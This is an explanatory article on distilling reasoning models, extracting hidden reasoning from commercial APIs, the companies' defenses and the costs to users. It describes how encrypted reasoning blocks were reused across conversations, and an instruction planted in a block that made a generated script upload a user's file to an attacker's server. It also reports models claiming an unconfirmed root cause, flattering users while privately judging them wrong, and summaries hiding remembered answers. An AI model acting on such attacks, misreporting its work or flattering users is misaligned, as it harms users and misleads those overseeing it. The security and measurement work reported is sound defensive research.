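In about 47% of the damaging traces, the answer appeared in the first fifth of the text, compared with 27% of the unaided traces. In the counting problem, such a trace might begin with the claim that the total should be 41, followed by a search for sums that produce 41. The student learned to do the same, although it wasn't given the answer at test time. It failed to finish within the token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other copy.

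This result is evidence against rebuilding traces, but weaker evidence than the 16.2-point loss on MATH500 suggests. Most of the loss came from asking the model to reason toward the answer, and seeing the answer did little damage by itself. When Lee and colleagues showed the answer but told the model to derive the solution first, the loss fell to 4.3 points, and with more neutral instructions it fell to about one point. They found no loss on multiple-choice questions. Trace inversion may avoid much of the problem because its inversion model imitates traces that the surrogate wrote without knowing the answer. The student in this experiment also started at 95%, so its score could fall much further than it could rise.

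### Learning from final answers alone

In November 2026, Shen, Fu and colleagues addressed this weakness in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*. They train one inversion model to tell real traces from imitations, so that it can work on any teacher without seeing a summary. Four open models (from DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen) answered the same programming problems, and the researchers kept their real traces. The models then wrote imitation traces for one another's answers. From 433 problems, this produced 6,928 pairs of a real trace and an imitation for the same question and answer.

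The inversion model learns to favor the real trace in each pair, through a method called direct preference optimization:

loss = −log σ(β × [gain(real) − gain(imitation)])

A trace's gain is how much training has raised the log probability the model gives it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the difference between the two gains affects the loss. Both gains start at zero, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the real trace's log probability by 10 and lowers the imitation's by 10, the difference in brackets is 20, σ is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

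Shen and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed OpenAI model. The student was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a very small model with no instruction training. The table shows its scores on MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with answers from GPT-5.6-Luna and from DeepSeek.

| Source of the answers | Training text | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No training | 27.2 | 15.0 |
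| GPT-5.6-Luna | Answers only | 42.8 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Rebuilt traces and answers | 51.8 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek | Rebuilt traces and answers | 57.9 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek | Real traces and answers | 49.3 | 23.0 |

Answers alone gave the student 64% of its total gain on GSM8K and 57% on MATH500. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' student collapsed when it was trained on answers and summaries. The difference is probably mostly due to how capable the students were before training. A model that solves 15% of the problems can learn from any worked answer, but one that solves 71% already reasons better than a short answer can demonstrate.

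The table has no row for a student trained on an open model's traces without anything from Luna, but the DeepSeek rows come close. The student learned more from traces rebuilt around DeepSeek's answers than from those rebuilt around Luna's. So this experiment, like the one with R1, doesn't show that the student got anything from a closed model that it couldn't have got from an open one.

Surprisingly, students trained on rebuilt traces did better than students trained on real ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, across four open teachers and three tests of mathematics and science. A 1.5-billion-parameter student may be too small to imitate a strong model's long reasoning, as Griot and colleagues suspected of their smallest student, and may do better with the plainer text of a 4-billion-parameter inversion model. Each score comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could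 reverse in another run.

Shen and colleagues also reran trace inversion with their own student, and it did worse than their method in all 12 comparisons. With DeepSeek's answers it reached 28.5% on GSM8K, hardly better than no training. They gave it no summaries and used a different inversion model from the original, and researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Even so, the rerun suggests that the results depend heavily on the set-up.

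The answers seem to carry a little information about how each model reasons. Another model judged which of two rebuilt reasoning traces was more like a teacher's real one, and it chose the trace built from that teacher's own answer 57 to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This held for a teacher the inversion model had never trained on. The judge could have been responding to phrasing and notation as much as to method, and the researchers don't claim to have recovered any model's actual reasoning.

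Safety behavior did not transfer as well. In three of four comparisons, students trained on real traces responded safely to harmful requests more often than students trained on rebuilt ones. With Kimi's answers, for example, the rates were 20% and 12%. All of these students were unsafe by ordinary standards, but the result fits the companies' warning that skills transfer more easily than safeguards.

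Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, rebuild traces without training an inversion model. They have one existing model write a trace from the question and the answer, and another clean it up. They turned to this after three methods of extracting the real trace from Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned nothing, and they report successful reconstructions for that model, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3. Success here means a well-formed trace. They measured one run, on a single mathematics problem, and the rebuilt trace was 1,297 tokens long, only about a third longer than Claude's answer. They trained no student, claim no gain in accuracy and describe the traces as proxies.

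Traces made this way may not teach a strong student much. Wang and colleagues forbid the writing model to reveal the answer before the end, which removes the symptom that Lee and colleagues measured but perhaps not the cause. In the earlier experiment, even traces that held the answer back lowered the student's score by 8.6 points if the model had written them to reach a known answer. Very small students might still benefit. When Shen and colleagues simply asked strong open models to write traces for DeepSeek's answers, their student reached between 34% and 46% on GSM8K, up from 27%.

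A student model can also learn from a teacher's answers without a rebuilt trace. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a second model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and reward the student when the second model mistakes its answer for the teacher's. The student learns from its own attempts, and the distiller doesn't need the teacher's token probabilities. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation of chat answers, but this is weak evidence of how well it handles hard reasoning.

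*EvoOPD* (2026) has the closed teacher model read the student model's attempts and write corrections. For example, the teacher could point out that the student had subtracted an overlap only once. The student then tries problems without help, and a program checks its answers. A provider would have trouble spotting this kind of distillation, because a request to find the mistake in a solution looks like a request from someone doing homework.

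### Chinese researchers and o1's answers

Distillers were working from visible output within weeks of OpenAI hiding o1's reasoning. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports the findings. In one case, in November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them into Chinese with GPT-4o mini. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in the two languages.

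*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the case, describes two experiments. Its best-known result comes from training a mathematical version of Qwen on tens of thousands of samples from o1-mini, not from those 5,000 answers. The trained model solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12 for o1-preview, a difference that could easily be chance. o1-mini solved 21, so the student remained well behind its teacher. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of attempts to reproduce o1, also points out this gap and reports that the team had tried to recover the hidden reasoning by getting o1-mini to expand on its summaries.

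Huang and colleagues used the 5,000 answers, all about mathematics, to test whether reasoning habits would carry over to other subjects. Three experts rated the trained model's replies to 100 open-ended planning questions, and the scores rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one half and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other. On factual questions the model got slightly worse, partly because it began to invent web searches and their results. Its score on one of three safety tests fell from 92.0% to 86.5%, which the researchers attributed to the lack of safety examples in the training data. This drop is a small, early example of the problem that OpenAI now stresses.

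The team did not compare o1's output with any other source of long reasoning, so its results don't show how much of the improvement depended on o1. That hardly mattered to a distiller in November 2024, because DeepSeek had not yet released R1 and there was no comparable open model to learn from. Developers now have several. The researchers also warned that a distilled model can't surpass its teacher, and that a field that relies on distillation will stop training people to do original work.

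Reuters found the practice spreading into industry. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to write and refine training material in languages other than Chinese. In 2026 a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide programming work, and trained a smaller model on the plans. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answer without writing a hidden trace first, so hiding reasoning could not have prevented either project.

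## Whether hidden reasoning stays hidden

A distiller who can get the original trace doesn't need to rebuild it. In the summer of 2026, security researchers and distillers both found ways to recover readable text from the encrypted reasoning blocks that customers hold. The companies have since blocked the methods they know about and report that distillers now extract far less.

### The August 2026 disclosure

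On August 10, 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and Snyk published *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. They had recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models through the companies' own services, without breaking the encryption. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026), each provider's encrypted reasoning blocks were interchangeable between conversations, customers and models. A weakness in a provider's least protected model could therefore expose the reasoning of its stronger models.

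The flaw also affected developers, who often post logs of their work with AI models online, including the encrypted blocks. The researchers decoded 315,320 blocks from public repositories and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords. That is only about one credential per 1,700 blocks, but the developers couldn't read the blocks to find and remove the credentials before posting.

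The researchers also found dangerous information in the model's reasoning for some requests it had safely refused. A provider that checks only the visible answer therefore relies on the encryption to keep that information from the user.

The researchers ran their tests in early July and reported the flaw to the companies. The same attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the report, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman called his company's changes "short-term mitigations" and denied that the researchers had accessed its infrastructure or recovered encryption keys or personal data from its systems, The Indian Express reported. His denial is compatible with the paper, since the personal information came from logs that developers had published themselves.

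### Campaigns that the companies disclosed

Distillers were using similar methods the same month. OpenAI dates the first activity to the first week of July. Volume was low until July 24 and 25, when OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that fit an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. It then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users and says it had fully disrupted the campaign by July 28. As in the researchers' tests, the operators got the models to reproduce hidden reasoning as visible text without breaking the encryption.

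The 16,000 requests were attempts, and Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI didn't say how many succeeded or which models were involved. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train one small model, so even if every request had produced a full trace, the traces from those two days would have been useful mainly for a small experiment or for testing a method before using it on a larger scale.

OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to one group. It linked a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link and declined to share more "for security reasons". In November OpenAI also attributed some attempts to DeepSeek.

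Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a ten-day period in which Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day, which is less than many ordinary customers send. According to the report, Moonshot also saved Claude's encrypted reasoning and recovered the full traces in later sessions.

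Relaying customers' requests also gives a distiller, for free, a varied set of realistic questions that would be expensive to write in bulk. According to The Tribune, one relayed query was a request to analyze surveillance footage and was linked to China's military.

Google has reported the largest numbers. Its threat intelligence group said in September 2026 that some coordinated campaigns exceeded 100 million prompts, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*. That figure includes prompts of any kind, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 16,000 extraction requests. Earlier that year, Google described extraction attempts by researchers and by companies around the world, so the practice isn't confined to China.

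In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) and listed the extraction of reasoning among the companies' more advanced tactics. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on September 9 that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

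### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. Some experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source because the two models launched so close together (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Xinmei Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the claim and that some credited the model's own technical innovations.

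Moonshot denied creating K3 through distillation. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI's later accusation doesn't contradict the denial, because the burst of requests on July 24 and 25 came after Moonshot unveiled K3 and could only have helped a later model.

The August paper has the most direct public evidence about K3. The researchers gave several open-weight models 90 questions, each with the first few words of a trace they had captured from a closed model, and compared what the models wrote next. For certain prompts, K3's text was strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines, did not show this similarity to Claude Opus, so not all reasoning models share it.

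But the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". K3 could have picked up the style from transcripts other people had posted or sold, or from another model that had learned from Claude. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full thinking to everyone in 2025, so plenty of similar text was already in circulation. The result makes it more likely that Claude's reasoning reached K3, but it doesn't show who collected the reasoning, when, or how much it contributed to K3's abilities. The test also didn't involve Fable, the model Kratsios named.

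### How the companies protect the trace now

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe three kinds of control. The first limits where an encrypted block works. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* that OpenAI ties the reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it. In the counting problem, a customer who changed "3 or 5" to "3 or 7" partway through would lose the reasoning about multiples of 5.

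Older OpenAI models can't read the new models' blocks either, which removes the weak point that the August researchers found. Anthropic has made the same change, alongside its rule that ties blocks to the account that created them, according to *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* on the French technology site KultureGeek. These controls are the most dependable of the three, because a stolen block doesn't work elsewhere even if the company never recognizes the attack. They do cause some problems for honest developers, who sometimes have good reasons to edit a conversation.

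Someone can still persuade a model to write out its reasoning within the original conversation, so the companies also screen requests and answers. OpenAI trained its new models to recognize and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, and its classifiers look for both these attempts and leaked reasoning. After the July campaign, it also began to hold back output mid-response if it might expose reasoning. Anthropic screens with a two-stage classifier that it calls roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons. It says the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests.

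That rate is low, but extraction attempts may be rare too. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt, and the classifier catches 99% of attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of other requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag 990 attempts and 999 innocent requests. About half of its flags would be wrong, so a flag justifies blocking one request but is a poor reason to ban a customer.

The companies also look for patterns across accounts when deciding which ones to ban. In February, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking for data analysis with transparent reasoning, which looks harmless from one customer but shows a campaign when tens of thousands of variations come from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Payment methods and the timing of requests also help connect accounts. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after an operation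 began. OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, with a marked increase over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable.

Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block, so a distiller can't keep trying to get past them for free. Customers whose requests the filters block by mistake pay too.

### What the reported figures measure

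Anthropic estimates that distillers now extract 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens from Claude, according to The Straits Times, but it calls the evidence early. A distiller who used to collect 300,000 traces would still get between 3,000 and 30,000. Even 3,000 is three times what *s1* used, though a company trying to match Claude would need far more.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes. If distillers have found a method that Anthropic doesn't know about, its count would fall while they kept collecting. The figure also covers only Anthropic's own platform, as KultureGeek notes, so it can't show whether the distillers gave up or moved elsewhere. They may have moved, since the American agencies describe distillers who switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, including through cloud companies and resellers that offer the same models.

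OpenAI's figures come from a test, so they don't depend on catching real distillers. Six attacker models tried to recover hidden reasoning from either an earlier request or the current one, adapting their attacks to the system's responses. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. The table below gives the success rates, and its last two columns are calculated from them.

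| Target and model | Success rate | Attempts per success | Successes in 16,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reasoning, GPT-6 Astra | 54.0% | 1.9 | 8,640 |
| Earlier reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.2% | 500 | 32 |
| Current reasoning, GPT-6 Astra | 22.9% | 4.4 | 3,664 |
| Current reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.9% | 111 | 144 |

The success rate of the best attack fell from 54.0% on the older model to 0.9% on the newer one, so a distiller now needs about 60 times as many attempts. The best attack on the older model targeted earlier reasoning, while the best attack on the newer one targets current reasoning. Headlines repeated the fall from 54.0% to 0.2%, which is for the attack on earlier reasoning alone and would mean 270 times as many attempts. That overstates the improvement, because a distiller will use whichever attack works best.

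A rate of 0.9% would be alarming if one success were enough, as it is for someone trying to read the reasoning in a single leaked log. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the success rate. With p at 0.009, the chance passes 50% after 77 attempts. A distiller has a different problem, because one trace is nearly worthless and the cost of each additional one stays high. Collecting 1,000 traces would take about 111,000 attempts, and collecting 800,000 would take about 89 million. Google's figures suggest that some distillers can send that many prompts. But they would have to do so with requests that the classifiers look for, while OpenAI bans their accounts, so the real cost is probably much higher than the table implies.

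The test's success rates are averages, so one attacker model may have done much better than the other five. Automated attackers also tend to refine attacks within the system the testers set up, whereas the August researchers found a flaw in the system itself. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that nobody will find another such flaw.

OpenAI is extending some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, according to OKdiario. In September, OpenAI was still working to give models hosted by its partners the same protections as its own services, and said that attacks through tool output needed further checks. It also warned that other systems that let customers hold reasoning and send it back may have related flaws.

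### Testing against a realistic distiller

The success rate of a defense depends on what its designers assume about the attacker. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, propose that developers state those assumptions in three parts:

- the query budget, Q, which is the total number of requests the attacker can send
- the data budget, D, which is the number of different questions the attacker has
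- the interface profile, P, which covers what the attacker can put in, what the provider does to the output, and what comes back

Researchers usually test a defense as if Q and D were equal, with the attacker asking each question once and training on every answer. Libon and colleagues showed how much this matters for antidistillation sampling, a defense that leaves the trace visible but makes the teacher favor words that a student would learn badly from. In the defense's original tests, settings that lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20% lowered the student's by about 40%.

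The ETH researchers used the same models and the same 5,231 grade-school mathematics problems, but a slightly more determined attacker. The defense often made the teacher repeat itself. Deleting the repeated passages took no extra requests and raised the student's score above its level before distillation. When the attacker could also send two requests per question and retry the wrong answers, the student's score recovered almost completely at the defense's three mildest settings. Letting the attacker choose the first word of each response added about five more percentage points.

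Ordinary customers retry failed requests, so it is reasonable to assume that an attacker will too. If the teacher is still right 70% of the time under the defense, and each attempt is independent, a customer needs about 1.4 requests (1/0.7) on average to get a correct answer. Libon and colleagues argue that a test should allow the attacker at least as many. At the stronger settings, that allowance was enough for near-complete recovery.

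Libon and colleagues' case study used small open models, so its numbers don't carry over to Claude or GPT-6.2. But the August disclosure supports their point about interfaces. The encryption was sound, and the hidden reasoning leaked because the interface accepted blocks where its designers hadn't expected them. Libon and colleagues recommend testing a defense again whenever the interface changes, and a test of a company's own API is weak evidence about the same model on a partner's cloud. By their standard, a success rate such as 0.2% should also be reported with results for several budgets, including one that a well-funded company could afford.

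Some defenses already in use alter what the model receives or returns. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed Anthropic adding invented tool definitions to some sessions to spoil the data for distillers. Google also says it has reduced the usefulness of what distillers collect. But the American agencies report that Chinese distillers check their data for signs of such countermeasures. Distillers who notice them can discard the spoiled examples, so these defenses also need to be tested against attackers who react.

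The distiller can also adapt during training. *The Distillation Game* (2026), which treats distillation as a contest between a provider and a student, recommends judging defenses against students that filter the data or give the most useful examples more weight. Such students learned substantially more than ordinary tests suggested, according to Libon and colleagues. Javaheri and colleagues add that later reinforcement learning breaks some defenses that look effective right after distillation, so tests should include it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's extraction figures show only how often a distiller gets the hidden trace, not how good a model it could train from the answers, summaries and tool use that remain visible.

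## What users and developers lose

Defenses against distillation also harm honest customers, but the harm is hard to measure. Most of the evidence on debugging is testimony, often written in anger. The evidence on summaries and private data is better, because for part of the summer of 2026 outside researchers could compare the hidden reasoning with what customers had received.

### Debugging

When Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries in May 2025, developers who had been working with the full text suddenly lost access to it. Many of them complained in *Massive Regression* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum whose opening post drew 107 likes.

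Several developers explained how they had used Gemini's raw thoughts. A trace often starts by breaking down the request, so a developer who had worded something badly could see the misreading in the first paragraph, stop the model and fix the prompt. One who liked to have Gemini list 200 ideas, rate them and pick ten now waited up to five minutes for anything useful, instead of seconds. Others had used the trace to find important context they had left out of a prompt, because it showed what Gemini had assumed instead, which was often missing from the answer.

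The most serious fault reported in *Massive Regression* is that Gemini never processed a document. One user had seen this in the trace, while the answer was written as if Gemini had found the document. If someone uploads a contract and asks for its notice period, but the upload fails, an answer of "30 days" would look reasonable because many contracts have that notice period. The trace would show that the model had no contract to read. Users reported that the new summaries mostly consisted of sentences like "I started working on this", which could appear whether or not the model had read the contract.

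Some users also found more candid feedback in the trace than in the answer. Gemini's raw thoughts might include a judgment that the user was clearly wrong and a plan to stay positive, while the answer contained only praise.

Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in *Massive Regression* that the change was "purely cosmetic" because the model still reasoned in full before its thoughts were summarized. He said summaries made the Gemini app better because very few people read the thoughts there. But he accepted that developers had a real use for the raw text, which he said was why Google had left it in AI Studio after removing it from the API. He called bringing it back "something we can explore", and could imagine raw thoughts becoming a critical requirement of all AI systems as models did more of their work while reasoning.

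Google conceded in another reply, in *Massive Regression*, that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions. In a third reply, it promised earlier notice of changes and asked developers to help set the right level of detail for the summaries. Google still returns only summaries for Gemini 3.

Forum threads attract upset users, and some in this one were upset about something other than the summaries. Google had recently replaced a popular version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with one that many users thought was worse, and a few of them blamed the summaries for bad answers that, according to Kilpatrick, the summaries couldn't have caused. The users also didn't measure how much longer a repair took without the trace. But they were fairly consistent about what they had used the trace for, and Google agreed with them even though it had good reason to dispute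 the point.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), the August paper on recovering hidden reasoning, prints at length a GPT-5 trace that is a fuller example than any of the complaints. A user had asked the model to fix a small operating system that failed to display its welcome message. GPT-5 suspected that the routine that clears memory at start-up was also wiping the stored text. It checked the addresses, found that the clearing began after the text ended, and concluded that the cause had to be something else. Much later, still without an explanation, it returned to the same routine and planned to tell the user it was the root cause, while noting that it couldn't identify the faulty code.

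A developer who had read that trace would distrust any answer that blamed the memory routine. A summary such as "examined how start-up clears memory" would be accurate but would give the developer no warning.

### What summaries leave out

Gemini users complained in *Massive Regression* that the summaries were "often just plain wrong" because the smaller model writing them misread the main model's reasoning. The users couldn't prove this because they could no longer see the reasoning traces.

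In July 2026 Panfilov and colleagues compared 18 recovered reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the summaries that the companies returned. They reported that the recovered text was about five times as long as the summaries. In half of the Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. Some summaries left out the mathematics.

One of the Opus examples is a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model is given the sides and two angles of a pentagon and must find the smallest possible total distance from one point to all five corners. The summary describes an orderly solution in which the model applies the law of cosines, notices that two of the triangles have right angles, and sets up coordinates. In the trace, the model first recognizes a known contest problem and gives the correct answer, 60. It then attributes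 the problem to the 2019 contest and tries several times to recall the official solution, between calculations like those in the summary.

The summary isn't false, since the trace contains some of the same geometry, but a customer reading the summary would think the model had worked out the answer of 60, when it seems to have remembered it. That matters to anyone choosing a model for its skill at such problems, because a remembered answer is poor evidence of how the model will do on a new one.

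The GPT-5.6 Sol example, also from the 2025 contest, is about grouping letters into pairs at random. In the trace, the model uses a dense case analysis to find that 1,920 of the 10,395 possible pairings are favorable, reduces the fraction to 128/693, and ends with a short passage on how to format the reply. The summary covers only that last passage, so a customer could not use it to check the count.

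These 33 traces are a small sample. Models are also most likely to remember answers when the problems come from contests, so the share of Opus traces that start with a remembered answer would probably be lower for a company's own code. The recovered text may contain small errors, since another model transcribed it. But Panfilov and colleagues came across a considerable number of bad summaries while reading the traces for other reasons, and call the finding surprising.

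Users sometimes get no summary at all. According to *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, developers have traced missing summaries in several programming tools that use OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to the text that OpenAI's servers were sending. Some summaries contained only an empty comment marker, the kind web pages use for invisible notes. In 2025, one Gemini user reported that the thinking often disappeared altogether in conversations in Chinese.

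### Bills for text that customers can't read

In OpenAI's joke example, 128 of the 148 output tokens, or 86%, were reasoning. A developer who spends $10,000 a month on output in that proportion pays about $8,600 for text that only the provider can count. If the provider overcounted it by 5%, the developer would lose about $400 a month and probably wouldn't notice. For this reason, one developer in *Massive Regression* complained that hiding the thoughts removed all accountability.

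There is no sign that the providers overcount reasoning tokens, and the August paper includes an incidental check. Panfilov and colleagues gave 120 programming problems to each of several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, recovered the traces, and compared their length with the number of reasoning tokens billed. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three companies, and between 82% and 89% of the traces came within 5% of the billed length.

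They assumed that the bills were right and used them to check that the recovered text was complete. The same comparison can also be used to check the bills. If a provider had been adding 20% to its counts, the recovered traces would have been about 17% shorter than billed. The bills could be wrong only if the model that transcribed the traces had happened to pad them by the same proportion.

The audit covered only one kind of problem in July 2026. The researchers measured the recovered text with the companies' own token counters, although customers can test those counters on text they can read. Customers can't repeat the audit because the companies have since closed the flaw that made it possible. A provider could restore some accountability by letting an independent auditor count the tokens in a random sample of traces on the provider's own servers, without revealing anything to rivals.

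Even with an accurate count, customers can't tell whether the reasoning was worth paying for. In the operating system case, GPT-5 went over the same few suspects repeatedly, at one point writing "Ok I'm stuck", and the user paid for every repetition. One experienced Gemini developer had used the raw thoughts to spot when the model was going around in circles, then deleted that text from the conversation so that it wouldn't distract the model later.

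### Whether the trace helps people judge an answer

A trace helps someone decide whether to trust an answer only if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a careful reader with no trace accepts 75 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. If the traces are fluent and persuasive, the same reader might trust the model more and accept all 80 right answers, but also 15 wrong ones.

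Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, doubts that the raw text is a good guide. He told VentureBeat (*Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*) that most users can't make sense of it, and that DeepSeek-R1 "produces 30 pages of pseudo-English in solving a simple planning problem". He said one cynical explanation for OpenAI hiding o1's traces is that people would have noticed how incoherent they were.

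The recovered traces support him on readability, at least for OpenAI's models. GPT-5's reasoning about the operating system includes the lines "Time soared" and "Focus on marinade", and breaks off mid-sentence dozens of times. Panfilov and colleagues found this kind of text more often in GPT models than in Claude or Gemini. Readable text can also mislead, because a model can make a guess look like a proof by writing subtly illogical steps that a reader may not notice.

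Kambhampati also questions whether the text reflects how the model got its answer. In a paper, he and his co-authors point out that the reinforcement learning used to train the latest reasoning models checks only the final result, so it does not reward a trace for being a truthful account. VentureBeat reports that in several experiments, models trained on false traces with correct results learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully chosen traces.

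He thinks people would probably understand a summary better than the trace. A teacher may solve a new problem with many false starts and then explain the solution in whatever order helps the students. But he adds that the summary, like the trace, may not reflect what the model did.

In one study, readers found summaries less informative than a fuller version of the same reasoning. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, had 31 people compare a rewritten trace, which kept nearly all of the original content, with the original and with a summary. Each person made each comparison twice, which gave 62 judgments of each kind. Most found the rewritten trace about as informative as the original, and they clearly preferred it to the summary. But the researchers asked only which text was more informative. They didn't test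 whether people who read the longer text were better at rejecting wrong answers.

The debugging cases suggest that a trace is better evidence that an answer is wrong than that it is right. If the trace shows that the model never received the contract, the user can throw the answer away even if the rest of the trace is unfaithful. A neat derivation proves much less, since the model may have known the answer from the start. Summaries seem to lose the more useful evidence, because a summarizer condensing thousands of tokens will tend to keep the main argument and drop the admissions and reversals. In the pentagon problem, the summary made the reasoning look more trustworthy than it was.

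### What the 2026 defenses cost

In August 2026, Ronacher wrote a blog post explaining how models separate their reasoning from their answers, and asked GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to check the post's spelling and grammar. Safety filters blocked the request. Ronacher switched to Kimi, a model from Moonshot, the company OpenAI linked to the July extraction campaign.

Anthropic says that its classifier wrongly flags fewer than one request in 1,000, but an agent working on a long programming job may send hundreds of requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors fell at random, a job with 500 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Errors probably don't fall at random, though. People who write about reasoning models, or who ask a model to explain its steps while they look for a fault, send requests that look more like extraction attempts, so they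 will get most of the false alarms.

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, so part of the cost falls on customers who were blocked by mistake. Depending on how Anthropic prices a block, the charge could be large late in a long job, because each request resends the whole conversation. Anthropic could refund these customers on appeal and still deter distillers, who would be reluctant to draw attention to their accounts by appealing.

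Tying the reasoning to the conversation it came from also has drawbacks. Panfilov and colleagues recommended it but warned that providers might have to redesign two routine practices: compacting a long session to save tokens and switching models partway through. With OpenAI's newest models, a developer who shortens an early message to save money may have to pay for the model to repeat its reasoning.

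The August researchers examined encrypted blocks in 6,708 public logs of work with AI agents. In 328 of the logs (4.9%), the hidden reasoning contained at least one real piece of sensitive information. After the researchers removed duplicates and logs from benchmark tests, 704 items remained. Most of these also appeared in the readable part of the log, so they were exposed even without the hidden reasoning. But 64 appeared only in the hidden reasoning, including two passwords and 11 API keys, which give access to paid services.

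Some owners may have deleted those 64 items from the readable text before publishing. Others may never have typed them in that session, because the model can bring in details from its memory of earlier work. Asking an agent to remove private information from a session can also cause a leak, because the model lists the values to remove in its reasoning. In one log, GPT-5.2 Codex, a programming model, repeated the API keys that had to be removed before the project went public, and the published log included the encrypted block containing that reasoning.

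Panfilov and colleagues advise users to delete every block before sharing a log, but then other people can't continue the work with the model's reasoning intact. Teams that have already published logs should treat any secret the agent handled as exposed. The companies' fixes make it harder for strangers to read old blocks, but they don't help if someone decoded those blocks earlier.

Users can't see what other people have put in a block, either. The researchers planted an instruction in one, attached it to a new conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked for a script to add a thank-you slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and also uploaded the file to a server the attacker controlled. Nothing in the visible conversation mentioned uploading. The attack no longer works, but a user could have found the instruction by searching a readable trace.

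### Rewriting the traces

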